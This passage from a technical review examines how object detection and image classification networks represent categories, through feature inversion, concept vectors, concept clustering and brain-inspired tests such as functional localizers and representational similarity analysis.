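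Differences in clarity probably explain a good part of this. RetinaNet scores much higher on images from Faster R-CNN (74.6) than on images from FCOS (56.2), and FCOS scores higher on images from Faster R-CNN (75.1) than on images from RetinaNet (61.0). Faster R-CNN's images seem to be easier to recognize, which fits their clearer outlines. Shared cues alone would explain these scores only if each single-stage network had more in common with Faster R-CNN than with the other single-stage network, which seems less likely.

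Comparing scores within a row avoids this problem because every network in a row is tested on the same images. Mask R-CNN scores 11 points higher than FCOS on Faster R-CNN's images, but 5.5 points lower on RetinaNet's. This reversal is some evidence that single-stage networks share cues, as Cao and Johnson conclude, but these networks might just handle unclear images better. The evidence that Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are similar is stronger, with scores of 86.1 and 86.3 in the two directions. Their similarity is also the least surprising result, since Mask R-CNN is a Faster R-CNN with an extra output.

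The asymmetry could also come from a difference in what the networks require. For example, RetinaNet might need only a wheel and some windows to detect a car, while Faster R-CNN also needs the overall outline. Both networks would then detect cars in the images synthesized from Faster R-CNN, but only RetinaNet would detect them in the images synthesized from RetinaNet. The two networks would share part of their representation of cars, but a single score couldn't distinguish this from a difference in clarity.

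The second network can score low even when it gets the category right. If it found every object and named it correctly, but each box had an IoU of 0.62 with the true one, the boxes would count as correct at only three of the ten thresholds, and AP would be at most 30. The large objects in RetinaNet's images have vague outlines, so badly placed boxes could account for many of the points that Faster R-CNN loses on them. Scores at the loosest threshold would help settle this, but the table gives only the average.

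The mask scores show a similar effect within one network. When Cao and Johnson specified only boxes, Mask R-CNN scored 94.3 for boxes but 26.8 for masks on the images synthesized from it. When they specified the masks too, the mask score rose to 85.1. A box fixes a person's height and width but not their pose, so a synthesized person can be recognizable and still have a different outline from the person in the original photograph.

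### Category and position depend on different features

Mask R-CNN outputs a category, a box position and a mask for each region, so Cao and Johnson could synthesize images that had to match only some of these. Matching the category alone gave parts of the object without a clear arrangement, much like images synthesized from classifiers. Matching the box position alone gave blobs in the right places, with a rough shape typical of the category, such as the body and beak of a bird. Matching the mask alone gave a sharp outline but no eyes or feathers.

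They also examined photographs, using attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image influences an output. The category output depended mostly on local features such as animals' heads and the texture of hair. The box output depended more on the edges and corners of the object. These results are individual examples, not measurements over a whole data set, but they are consistent with the synthesized images.

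Cao and Johnson take this as a reason to doubt a common design in which the two outputs share almost all their weights. It also makes it harder to say that the network has a single representation of birds. The network has one output for the category "bird", but the box output also produces a bird-like shape, so information about birds reaches the final list by at least two routes. A unit might matter a lot for naming a bird but little for locating it. Testing this would mean removing units and measuring the errors in both naming and locating.

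### The same category at different sizes

For their experiments on size, Cao and Johnson simplified the task by raising one anchor's score for one category and ignoring where the network placed the box and what it detected elsewhere. They did this in both RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, using anchors with areas of $32^2$, $64^2$, $128^2$, $256^2$ and $512^2$ pixels.

At the two smallest sizes, objects have a clear overall shape and plausible surroundings. Dogs appear near people, and cars on roads or next to houses. At the middle size, dogs have faces and legs, cars have wheels and windows, and some context remains, such as a motorcycle in front of a car. At the two largest sizes, especially the largest, objects break up into disconnected parts and patches of texture, with little context.

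So the images that produce a high dog score at 32 pixels look quite different from those that produce one at 512 pixels. Zhou and colleagues had found something similar inside a scene classifier, where different units responded to people of different sizes. The synthesized images don't show whether detection networks also have separate units for each size, because Cao and Johnson optimized outputs and did not examine hidden units.

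The architecture may contribute to the difference. In CVPR's *Base-RetinaNet.yaml*, a copy of RetinaNet's settings, each of the five base anchor sizes corresponds to a level of the feature pyramid. The network therefore scores small and large dogs from different activation maps and has to recognize dogs in both. The same settings resize training photographs so that the shorter side is 640 to 800 pixels. If the synthesized images were about that size, a box 512 pixels wide would leave little room for a road or a house, which could partly explain the missing context around large objects.

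Cao and Johnson therefore checked the role of texture on real photographs. They used style transfer, which repaints an image in the texture of another while keeping its layout. They applied it to every object in the COCO validation set, changing only the pixels inside the object's outline, and recorded how the probability of the right category and the position of the box changed.

The probability fell for objects of all sizes, but much more for large objects than for small ones. The predicted boxes changed less, and their overlap with the true boxes improved slightly, perhaps because the repainting sharpened the edges. This supports both earlier findings, that texture matters more for large objects and more for the category than for the position. Faster R-CNN lost slightly less probability than RetinaNet, which suggests that it depends somewhat more on shape.

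The test has some weaknesses as a measure of texture. A 32-pixel dog has hardly any visible texture to remove. The image also keeps the dog's background, which may be much of what the network uses to recognize it. And if large objects start with higher probabilities, their probabilities can drop by more. I expect the trend to remain after correcting for these problems, but it might well be weaker.

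### Surfboards near people, beds under cats

Raising one anchor's score for one category often added other objects to the image. Broccoli appeared near carrots, and beds and couches appeared below cats and dogs. To measure this, Cao and Johnson made 1,000 images per category, using the same anchor but different random starting images. They ran the network on these images and counted the other objects it detected with a confidence above 0.5.

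The added objects were fairly consistent for each category. Surfboards appeared near most of the people. The relation could be one-sided, since people appeared near more than 20 percent of beds but beds rarely appeared near people. Surfboards and boats tended to be below a person, and umbrellas and birds above. Birds also appeared more often on the right, probably because of photographers' habits or chance in which images were collected.

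The optimization changed each image only to raise the chosen anchor's score, so a surfboard most likely appears because it raises the person score. If so, what the network has learned about people includes things that aren't part of a person. The asphalt under the buses in a unit's top photographs poses the same difficulty, but in the synthesized images the surroundings themselves seem to contribute to the score.

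The same network both produced and detected the surfboards, so the counts may include patterns that no other network, and no person, would recognize as a surfboard. Running a second network on the images would give a better count. To find out how much the network depends on surfboards to detect people, one could erase the surfboards from beach photographs and measure how far the person scores fall.

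### Four networks that probably share a starting point

Cao and Johnson chose the four networks to represent different designs, but the networks are less independent than that suggests. All four have a ResNet-50-FPN backbone, and most of them probably started from the same trained weights. According to Detectron2's model zoo documentation, its settings typically initialize some weights from a network trained on ImageNet and the rest at random.

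The settings for particular networks suggest that their starting weights came from a single source. MMDetection, another software library, has versions of Detectron2's RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN settings, and both start from a file called `R-50.pkl`. According to MMDetection's model zoo, this file contains the original ResNet-50 weights from MSRA, Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. An FCOS configuration, `fcos_imprv_R_50_FPN_1x.yaml`, also starts from MSRA's ResNet-50, although Cao and Johnson may have used a different version of FCOS.

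Brown and colleagues found that units in two networks' later layers match better when the networks share a few early blocks. The detection networks' backbones may have drifted apart as they continued training on COCO, but they presumably still have more in common than four networks that started from unrelated random weights. Some of the agreement in the transfer table could therefore come from the networks' ImageNet training, before they learned to detect objects.

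The study also used only one trained copy of each network. The 1,000 random starts per category varied the synthesis but left the network's weights unchanged. They therefore show that one trained Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet gives consistent results, but not whether a retrained one would give the same results.

A second copy would also make the transfer scores easier to interpret. If two Faster R-CNNs trained from different starts scored about 94 on each other's images, the 86.1 for Mask R-CNN would suggest that learning to draw masks changes which cues a network uses. If they scored about 86, the gap would be no larger than the ordinary difference between two training runs. Detectron2 offers a few networks trained without ImageNet weights, which could help isolate the effect of the shared starting point.

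Geirhos and colleagues' doubt about feature visualization also applies here, because an image that is enough for a detection may not show what the network uses on photographs. Cao and Johnson used simple penalties and blurring to keep their images natural, but *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) reports that images synthesized from classifiers with simple penalties remain far from the distribution of natural images. This objection applies less to the attribution and style-transfer results, which start from photographs, than to the findings about context and transfer between networks, which rest on synthesized images alone.

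### Newer detection networks

Some newer designs should be easier to invert. The transformer-based DETR and YOLO26 can both predict the final set of boxes directly, without a separate step to delete duplicates. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* describes both as supporting end-to-end detection. Researchers inverting these networks would still have to decide which prediction should become which object, but they could skip much of the procedure that Cao and Johnson needed.

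Researchers have reconstructed images from successive stages of detection transformers. The reconstructions preserve the shapes of objects in context and tolerate changes in colour. This kind of inversion shows how much information about a photograph a stage retains, whereas Cao and Johnson started from a list of categories and let the network determine the rest of the image. A stage could retain enough information to reconstruct a bus without having any one feature that represents buses.

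Much other work on explaining detection networks produces heat maps, each of which marks the pixels that influenced one detection in one photograph. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of the field, cites several such methods for YOLO and other networks. A researcher would have to compare many heat maps across sizes to learn whether a network recognizes small and large dogs by different features.

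Modern image generators could make synthesized objects look far more realistic, but the results would be harder to interpret. *VITAL* (2025) points out that when a method relies on a generative model, it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. This problem would be especially serious for the experiments on context, because a generator trained on beach photographs could add a surfboard whether or not the detection network responds to one.

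## Parts of a person inside YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN

Cao and Johnson compared the outputs of four detection networks, all with the same kind of backbone. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, looked inside three detection networks with different backbones. YOLOv5s uses DarkNet, SSD uses VGG, and their version of Faster R-CNN uses MobileNetV3. All three networks learned object detection on COCO, but their backbones differ too much to have started from the same weights.

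The comparison covers parts of a person, such as heads, legs and hair, not the category "person" itself. COCO labels people but not their heads or legs. If a detection network represents heads, it must have learned to do so as a by-product, much as the scene classifiers developed units for lamps.

### Fitting a concept vector from examples

A concept vector is a direction in a layer, fitted to represent a concept that a person can name. Using concept vectors assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, which *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis.

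To fit a concept vector for heads, a researcher runs images with and without heads through the network and records a layer's activations $x$. A linear classifier then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the images with heads and negative for the others. The concept vector is $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. If the classifier separates the groups badly, *FastCAV* (2025) interprets this as a sign that the network hasn't sufficiently learned the concept by that layer. This interpretation assumes that the layer would represent the concept linearly, but the layer might hold the information in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can pick out.

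Mikriukov and colleagues averaged each unit's activation map over all positions, so that a head gives roughly the same numbers wherever it appears. They then scored each image by the cosine similarity between these averages and the concept vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a made-up layer with three units and a concept vector for heads of (0.8, 0.6, 0), an image with average activations (4, 1, 0) scores $3.8/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.92$, and one with (1, 0, 4) scores $0.8/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.19$.

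Labelled photographs of body parts are scarce, so the researchers made their own training images. They mined YOLOv5 for concepts to find 100 patches each of heads, legs and torsos in COCO photographs, then pasted one to five patches of the same part onto random noise.

### Mining concepts without labels

Concept mining looks for recurring patterns in a layer's activations and leaves the naming until afterwards. Mikriukov and colleagues used a method called ICE, which is based on non-negative matrix factorization. Put the activations at every position of every image into a table $A$, with one row per position and one column per unit. The method approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones,

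$$A \approx S V, \qquad S \ge 0,\ V \ge 0.$$

Each row of $V$ is one mined concept vector, and $S$ gives the amount of each concept at each position. For example, if the concepts are (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a position with activations (6, 2, 1) contains two units of the first and one of the second. The amounts can't be negative, so concepts can only add to each other.

The amounts of one concept across an image form a coarse map, which the researchers enlarge to the size of the image to see what the concept covers. A person then has to judge whether these maps show heads, legs or nothing recognizable. The researchers choose the number of concepts in advance, using five per layer for photographs of faces and ten for COCO.

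### Two measures of similarity

The first measure compares mined concepts. For each concept, the researchers rescaled its map to run from 0 to 1 and kept the region above 0.25 as a mask. The similarity of concept $i$ in one network and concept $j$ in another is the average IoU of their masks over $N$ test images:

$$\mathrm{UCS}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{|M_i^k \cap M_j^k|}{|M_i^k \cup M_j^k|}.$$

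Here $M_i^k$ is the mask of concept $i$ on image $k$. Unlike Network Dissection, this measure compares one network's region with another's and needs no human-drawn outlines.

The second measure starts from concepts chosen in advance and fits a vector for each in both networks. The vectors themselves can't be compared, because unit 7 in YOLOv5 has no relation to unit 7 in SSD. Mikriukov and colleagues instead compared how the vectors score the same images. If $c_u^i$ is the vector for concept $i$ in layer $u$ and $x_{u,k}$ are that layer's activations on image $k$, the similarity of layers $u$ and $v$ is

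$$\mathrm{SFSS}_{u,v} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r\Big(\{\cos(c_u^i, x_{u,k})\}_{k=1}^N,\ \{\cos(c_v^i, x_{v,k})\}_{k=1}^N\Big),$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation over the $N$ images and $M$ is the number of concepts. The value is high if images with a high head score in one network also have a high head score in the other, and likewise for the other parts.

Mikriukov and colleagues describe this as a comparison of rankings, but Pearson correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores. If four images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 in one network and 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other, the rankings are identical but the correlation is only about 0.68. Mikriukov and colleagues note that a rank correlation would also work. Averaging over concepts can also hide differences, since a layer's scores could correlate well for heads and poorly for legs.

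### Faces match better than bodies

The face photographs came from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. The researchers mined concepts from 100 portraits and compared the masks on 100 others. In the best-matching layers, all five concepts matched one-to-one across the three networks, and the researchers could identify them as hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. When they changed the mask threshold, the matches for the upper and lower face were most stable between YOLOv5 and SSD. In less suitable pairs of layers, some concepts had several possible counterparts and others had none.

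For COCO, Mikriukov and colleagues used photographs with large, clearly visible people. They mined ten concepts per layer from 300 photographs and tested on 100. They inspected the most similar pairs and found matches for legs, heads and background. Other concepts had no counterpart or no clear meaning. They attribute this to the variety of the photographs, since one may show a whole skier and another a person at a table, and they recommend more uniform images for such comparisons. Uniform images may well make mining easier, but a detection network has to work on varied photographs, so the COCO result is more relevant here.

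By the second measure, too, layers were more similar on parts of the face than on parts of the body, and over a wider range of depths. Between SSD and YOLOv5, similarity was highest for layers at about the same relative depth, for example halfway through each network. MobileNetV3 instead had one region of high similarity near its beginning and another around its middle. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the design of its blocks, which may carry information through the network more effectively, but they didn't test this explanation by changing the blocks.

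The layers with the best-matching mined concepts fit the rule about depth only loosely. Mikriukov and colleagues list eleven layers per network, spread roughly evenly and numbered from 0 to 10. The best layers for faces are 3 in YOLOv5, one between 5 and 6 in SSD, and 9 in Faster R-CNN. For bodies, they are 4, 6 and 9. The loose fit is partly due to YOLOv5's list including layers beyond its backbone, which ends at layer 5. Relative to the backbone alone, YOLOv5's best layers are also fairly deep.

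### Do all architectures learn the same parts?

Mikriukov and colleagues provide evidence that three quite different networks each contain at least one layer in which some parts of a person can be matched. Their conclusion that networks learn similar concepts regardless of architecture is broader than this evidence supports.

The researchers found the one-to-one match in the layers whose concepts were most similar. Eleven layers in each of three networks already give 1,331 combinations, and the best of so many will look better than a typical one. Selection alone probably wouldn't produce five clean matches across three networks, but the layout of the photographs might contribute. CelebA's portraits show faces of similar size and position, with the hair at the top and the neck at the bottom, so two networks that only divided each picture into similar zones would score well. One could check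 this by comparing YOLOv5's mask for one portrait with SSD's mask for a different portrait. If the overlap hardly fell, the layout would explain most of the match. This objection applies less to the matches for heads and legs in COCO, because people there appear in many positions.

The second measure also favours YOLOv5's way of dividing up a person, because the patches for heads, legs, torsos and the four parts of the face all came from concepts mined in YOLOv5. SSD and Faster R-CNN still had to separate these parts with their own vectors, so the agreement is informative, but it doesn't show that they would have divided a person the same way. The mined concepts are better evidence of how each network divides a person, because they were mined from each network separately, and only some of them matched on COCO.

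Some agreement between networks may also be unrelated to training, as the correlations between Brown and colleagues' untrained networks suggest. Comparing untrained copies of the three detection networks in the same way would give a baseline.

As in Cao and Johnson's study, each architecture had only one trained copy, so a failed match could come from the architecture or just from the random initialization. Even a perfect match of heads and legs would not show that two networks represent a person the same way, because they could combine those parts differently. One might detect a person from a head alone, while the other also requires a torso below it.

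### Refitting the same vector fifteen times

Comparing concept vectors between networks would mean little if a vector changed with every fit. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measured how stable the vectors are in the same three detection networks and in three classifiers. They fitted each concept's vector 15 times per layer, with different starting conditions, and multiplied consistency by separability. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the 15 vectors. Separability is their average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a vector finds most images of the concept and raises few false alarms.

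They also compared three kinds of vector. One has a weight per unit, as in the comparison of networks. Another has a weight per position, and the third has a weight for every unit at every position. In the sixth of the ten SSD layers they tested, the results were:

| Weights of the vector | Consistency | Separability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per unit | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.909 |
| One per position | 0.730 | 0.421 | 0.307 |
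| One per unit and position | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.517 |

Vectors with one weight per position hardly separate the concepts. With three equally common concepts, a classifier that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 0.5. So in this layer, the combination of units that respond encodes which part an image shows, as Fong and Vedaldi found for classifiers. Vectors with a weight for every unit at every position separate the concepts well but differ a lot from one fit to the next, probably because 80 training images per concept are too few to determine so many weights.

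The highest products for vectors with one weight per unit were 0.915 in YOLOv5, 0.909 in SSD and 0.882 in Faster R-CNN. Random differences in fitting therefore can't explain much of the disagreement between networks in those layers. But all 15 fits used the same trained network, so these numbers don't measure whether a retrained YOLOv5 would represent heads similarly.

A stable vector also doesn't show that the network uses it. To test that, one can calculate whether an object's score would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly along the vector. Mikriukov and colleagues did this for 712 boxes in YOLOv5 and three body parts, or 2,136 cases, and found that the direction of the effect mostly stayed the same when they added a little noise to the image. In one layer, however, the effect was positive in 1,032 cases and negative in 1,057, and its direction depended on the noise in the other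 47. This even split probably comes from how they fitted the vectors. They trained the head vector to tell heads from legs and torsos, so moving along it also means moving away from the rest of the body, which needn't make anything look more like a person.

### One vector per category, or several clusters?

Fitting one vector to all examples of a category may hide differences between them. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* can't detect these differences because it gives each concept a single vector per layer. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, three of the same researchers fitted a separate vector to each photograph. Each vector weights a layer's units so that their combined activation map covers the object but not its surroundings. The researchers fitted 3,212 vectors for 19 COCO categories, then repeatedly merged the most similar ones into clusters.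 They did this for six networks, including YOLOv5 and the transformer-based DETR.

In both detection networks, the vectors for cars formed three clusters, for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the near and middle-distance clusters, perhaps because ImageNet photographs rarely show an object far away. The vectors for people clustered both by distance and by activity, with small groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. These clusters resemble Cao and Johnson's results, in which large and small dogs looked different and surfboards appeared near people, although the clusters come from real photographs and from inside the networks.

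The clusters don't prove that a network has three representations of cars. The researchers chose the clustering cut-off by hand, and each vector separates a car from one background. Suppose one unit responds to all cars and another to anything shiny. The fitted vector can use both units if the car is the only shiny thing in the photograph, but it has to rely on the first if the road is wet and shiny too. The two vectors would differ even though the same unit detects the car in both photographs.

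A better test is whether one vector works well for all the photographs. The researchers compared the average vector of the best-matching cluster with a single vector fitted to the whole category by Fong and Vedaldi's method. The cluster vectors covered the objects only about as well as the single vector or slightly better, even though choosing the best-matching cluster gave them an advantage. The best single unit did worst. So a category such as "car" contains variation, but one vector captures most of what several capture, at least for separating objects from their backgrounds.

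Separating a car from its background is easier than separating it from a truck. The researchers clustered the vectors for all the categories together and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. In the best of the three layers tested in each network, purity was 0.43 for YOLOv5 and 0.48 for DETR, so more than half of the vectors were in a cluster where another category was the most common. The networks may still be able to tell the categories apart, because a vector that picks out a cow on grass may mostly encode "not grass", and the same vector would work for a sheep.

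In all six networks, cars overlapped with trucks and buses, buses with trains, and cats with dogs. Other overlaps appeared in only some networks, such as boats with elephants in three of the classifiers, perhaps because both appear near water. The shared overlaps may partly come from COCO's labels, because "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and annotators sometimes labelled the same vehicle as two categories. The measure of overlap depends on the smallest distance between any two vectors from different categories, so a single vehicle labelled both "car" and "truck" could bring the separation close to zero.

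### Transformer-based detection networks

It is harder to say where DETR represents a category. Its encoder processes features at positions in the image, and its decoder turns a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, into predictions. As *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains, the queries compete, and training assigns each true object to a different query. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* covers only the backbone and the encoder, because the decoder's activations belong to queries instead of positions, so they can't be turned into activation maps. The categories were purer in the second of the encoder's six blocks (0.48) than in the last (0.22). The researchers suspect that the later blocks serve more specific tasks, so the last block isn't necessarily the best place to look for a category.

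Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, studied the decoders of two related networks. DINO-DETR detects a fixed list of categories, while Grounding DINO also takes text naming the objects to look for. In each decoder layer, they trained one linear model to reproduce the network's final categories and another to reproduce its boxes. In both networks, the linear models' accuracy started below its final level, fell in the middle layers and then rose steeply. For categories, this pattern appeared only on data sets with many categories.

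Nandigramwar and colleagues take the shared pattern as a sign that the two networks use similar mechanisms. But Grounding DINO extends DINO, so some similarity is expected. The accuracy curves also show only when a category becomes easy to read from the activations, so two networks could have identical curves and still use entirely different directions for "bus".

They also used a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from Grounding DINO, including some for animals, parts of objects and people playing outdoors. One responded to hands and was often active where the network predicted a knife or a phone, sometimes when neither was in view. They didn't look for these concepts in DINO-DETR. A search for concept studies of transformer-based detection networks from 2025 and 2026 found none that match concepts between separately trained copies, so it is unknown whether a retrained DETR would also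 divide cars into near, middle-distance and distant ones.

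## Tests from brain research applied to many networks

The studies of detection networks compared three or four networks at a time, with one trained copy of each. Neuroscientists have methods that suit larger comparisons, because they also need to find out whether two people represent faces or dogs alike without knowing which neurons in one brain correspond to which in the other. Two of these methods, the functional localizer and representational similarity analysis, also work on artificial networks, and researchers have used them on dozens at once.

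### Finding units with a localizer

A functional localizer is a short experiment that finds the parts of a person's brain that respond most to one category. The person looks at photographs of faces, bodies, places and words, often along with scrambled images, while a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner records activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. One region whose voxels respond more to faces than to the other categories is the fusiform face area (FFA). The same procedure finds the extrastriate body area (EBA) and the parahippocampal place area (PPA).

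Researchers apply this test to a network by running the photographs through it and selecting units by a similar rule. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, did this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They called a unit face-selective if its activation was significantly higher for faces than for every other category, and checked the selected units on separate photographs. In a late layer, 2.01 percent of units were selective for faces, 1.27 percent for bodies, 1.23 percent for words and 0.80 percent for places. These percentages treat each position in an activation map as a separate unit, so one channel can be counted many times. The network had never learned to classify faces or words, so the units selective for them are by-products, like the lamp units in scene classifiers.

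Lu and Wang then continued training a copy of the network, keeping the architecture and photographs the same but adding the task of producing a numerical description of each image's language content. This more than tripled the share of face-selective units in that layer, to 7.01 percent, and raised the shares for the other three categories, but the units became less selective. CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, showed the same pattern.

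The number of units that count as face-selective also depends on the definition. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four common criteria for face selectivity to a VGG-16 trained to recognize both faces and objects. One criterion, which requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other images, selected up to 20 percent of the units in a layer. The other three, which take more account of how much the responses vary, selected at most 3 percent. Lado and Dobs also ranked whole channels by lesioning, which means disabling part of a network to see what it can no longer do. Even the criterion that agreed best with this ranking had an absolute correlation of only 0.29 with it. A localizer therefore finds units that prefer faces, but is a poor guide to which of them the network relies on most.

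A preference can also be statistically significant but weak. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, a 2026 paper, describes a cluster of 309 body-selective units with a *p*-value below 0.001. Their average selectivity was $d' = 0.21$, where $d'$ is the difference between two mean responses divided by the typical spread of the responses. If the responses are normally distributed with equal spread, such a unit responds more strongly to a random photograph of a body than to a random photograph of something else only about 56 percent of the time. The units also responded to faces nearly as strongly as to bodies.

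### Thirty-five networks and eight people

In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) applied a standard human localizer to 35 networks. Every pretrained network had robust category-selective units, but the untrained networks did not. The source is an abstract for a Vision Sciences Society poster, so it gives few details of the methods.

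The result for untrained networks conflicts with earlier work. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found that face-selective units emerge robustly in networks with random weights, and that an untrained network can use them to detect faces. The conflict might come from the criterion for selectivity, since Lado and Dobs found that selectivity measures agreed less in an untrained network than in a trained one from the middle layers onward. Photographs of faces also share a similar layout, so a unit that detects a random mixture of edges could respond more strongly to them than to other images without representing faces in any useful sense.

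To judge whether the trained networks' units respond as the human regions do, Dipani and Ratan Murty first measured how similar people are to one another. They used the responses of eight people to 515 photographs in nine category-selective brain regions. Their univariate test presumably compares a region's average response to each photograph, and their multivariate test the pattern of responses within the region. The median correlations were:

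| Comparison | Univariate | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Between networks and people | 0.56 | 0.21 |

No network matched the agreement between people across all regions. For example, the networks' units didn't reproduce three patterns found in people: the FFA responds about equally to human and animal faces, the PPA responds less to a scene if there are people in it, and clothing has little effect on the EBA.

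The abstract reports no correlations between networks, and the networks' correlations with human brain responses don't determine them. If two networks each have a correlation of $r$ with the same brain responses, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from $2r^2 - 1$ to 1. For $r = 0.56$, that is from −0.37 to 1. The networks could share one non-human way of responding to faces, or each could have its own. Other researchers found that networks resembled one another about as much as monkeys resembled one another, but that networks and monkeys resembled each other less. That suggests networks have something in common that brains lack, although the study compared strategies for recognizing images and didn't use a localizer.

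Researchers also disagree about what the selected units do. Dipani and Ratan Murty found them neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the corresponding human brain regions. But Prince, Alvarez and Konkle had earlier found that, in networks trained without labels, units selected in advance could predict responses in all the corresponding regions, and lesioning the units for one category caused specific recognition problems. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a unit can matter for recognizing faces in a network without being needed to predict a brain region's responses. Other units may carry much the same information.

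The localizer results add little support for the claim that each category has a single unit, because a category can have hundreds of selective units. Faces, bodies, places and words are also much broader categories than "bus" or "dog", and a unit that prefers faces to the other tested categories might respond even more to something that wasn't tested.

### Comparing what two networks treat as alike

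Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole layers rather than selected units. A researcher shows a network a set of images and records in a table the distance between a layer's activations for each pair of images. The researcher then does the same for a second network and correlates the two tables. RSA is the standard way to test whether networks share a single representation in the loosest sense, which requires only that they respond similarly to the same images.

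Here is a made-up example with three objects and two units per network:

| Object | Network 1: A | Network 1: B | Network 2: C | Network 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cat | 5 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Bus | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

No unit in one network responds like a unit in the other. In Network 1, A responds only to the cat and B only to the bus, while in Network 2, C and D each respond to two of the three objects. But the dog and the cat are $\sqrt{5^2 + 0^2} = 5$ apart in Network 1 and $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ apart in Network 2. In both networks, the dog and the bus are 10 apart, and the cat and the bus are about 11.2 apart. The tables agree perfectly because the activations in Network 2 are a rotated and shifted copy of those in Network 1.

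Theiss and colleagues showed that RSA can also miss similarities between networks, because duplicated units change the tables. Suppose a third network has B and nine copies of A. The dog and the cat are now 15 apart, while the dog and the bus are still 10 apart, so RSA now treats the dog as more like the bus than the cat. Yet Network 1 has every kind of unit that the third network has. Real networks could easily differ in this way, since the number of units for a category depends on what the network learned to tell apart.

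Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures with human inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, using 62 images of faces, objects and places. They weighted combinations of features, and then whole layers, to improve each network's fit to the brain data, and tested the weights on images and people not used in the fitting. Reweighting improved the match by 124 percent, and afterwards all nine trained architectures did equally well. The networks therefore seem to have suitable features, but in different proportions from the brain. Equal scores don't show that the nine networks are alike, because each could match a different part of the brain data.

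### When an object moves or changes size

RSA can also test whether one network is consistent with itself. A researcher makes one table for a set of objects at one size or position and a second table for the same objects at another. The tables agree if, for example, a small dog is closer to a small cat than to a small bus, and a large dog is closer to a large cat than to a large bus.

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks do not develop brain-like transformation tolerant visual representations*, ran this test on human visual cortex and 14 convolutional networks. In people, the tables agreed better in later visual areas than in early ones. None of the networks showed this increase, although they varied in architecture and depth and some had recurrent connections. If anything, agreement fell in their later layers.

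Part of this contrast may come from the early layers of a network, which may be very consistent across positions even before training and so have little room to improve. In a convolutional layer, if two objects both move to the left, their activation maps do too, and the distance between the maps hardly changes. The structure of an early visual area in the brain doesn't guarantee this consistency. But this explanation doesn't cover the results for changes of size or why agreement would fall with depth.

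*Limits to visual representational correspondence* suggests that these networks learn to give many different views of an object the same label without preserving how the object relates to others. A network could then label both a small and a large dog correctly even if the small dog's activations were closer to a bus's and the large dog's were closer to a cat's.

*Understanding transformation tolerant visual object representations in the human brain* (2022) adds a test that bears more directly on whether a category has one direction. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell objects apart under one condition and tested it under another. In people, the classifier's success increased along the visual pathway, as did the agreement between tables. Eight convolutional networks lacked this pattern, including at least one trained on restyled photographs to encourage it to use shape. This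 fits Cao and Johnson's finding that synthesized dogs look different at different sizes. But a weaker trend with depth doesn't rule out a direction that works at every size, especially if a researcher fits it to examples of every size.

These results are evidence against a strong version of the loosest reading, even within one network. How similar two objects' representations are depends partly on the objects' size and position in the image, so a high correlation between two networks on centred, medium-sized objects may not hold for other photographs.

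### Ten networks from ten random starts

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, used RSA to compare ten trained copies each of two convolutional architectures, All-CNN-C and All-CNN-7. They trained every copy on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights between copies of the same architecture. Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between these copies. For each layer, they made a table of the 499,500 distances between all pairs of 1,000 test images, 100 per category. They then compared the tables for each architecture's 45 pairs of copies. Their measure, representational consistency, is the squared correlation between two tables.

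The copies were very similar in the first layer and became less similar in deeper layers. Consistency fell to 44 percent in All-CNN-C and 71 percent in All-CNN-7, equivalent to correlations of about 0.66 and 0.84. In ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, consistency was lowest in fc6, at 62 percent, and rose to 84 percent in the penultimate layer. For the smaller networks, changing only the starting weights reduced consistency about as much as training on entirely different photographs of the same categories.

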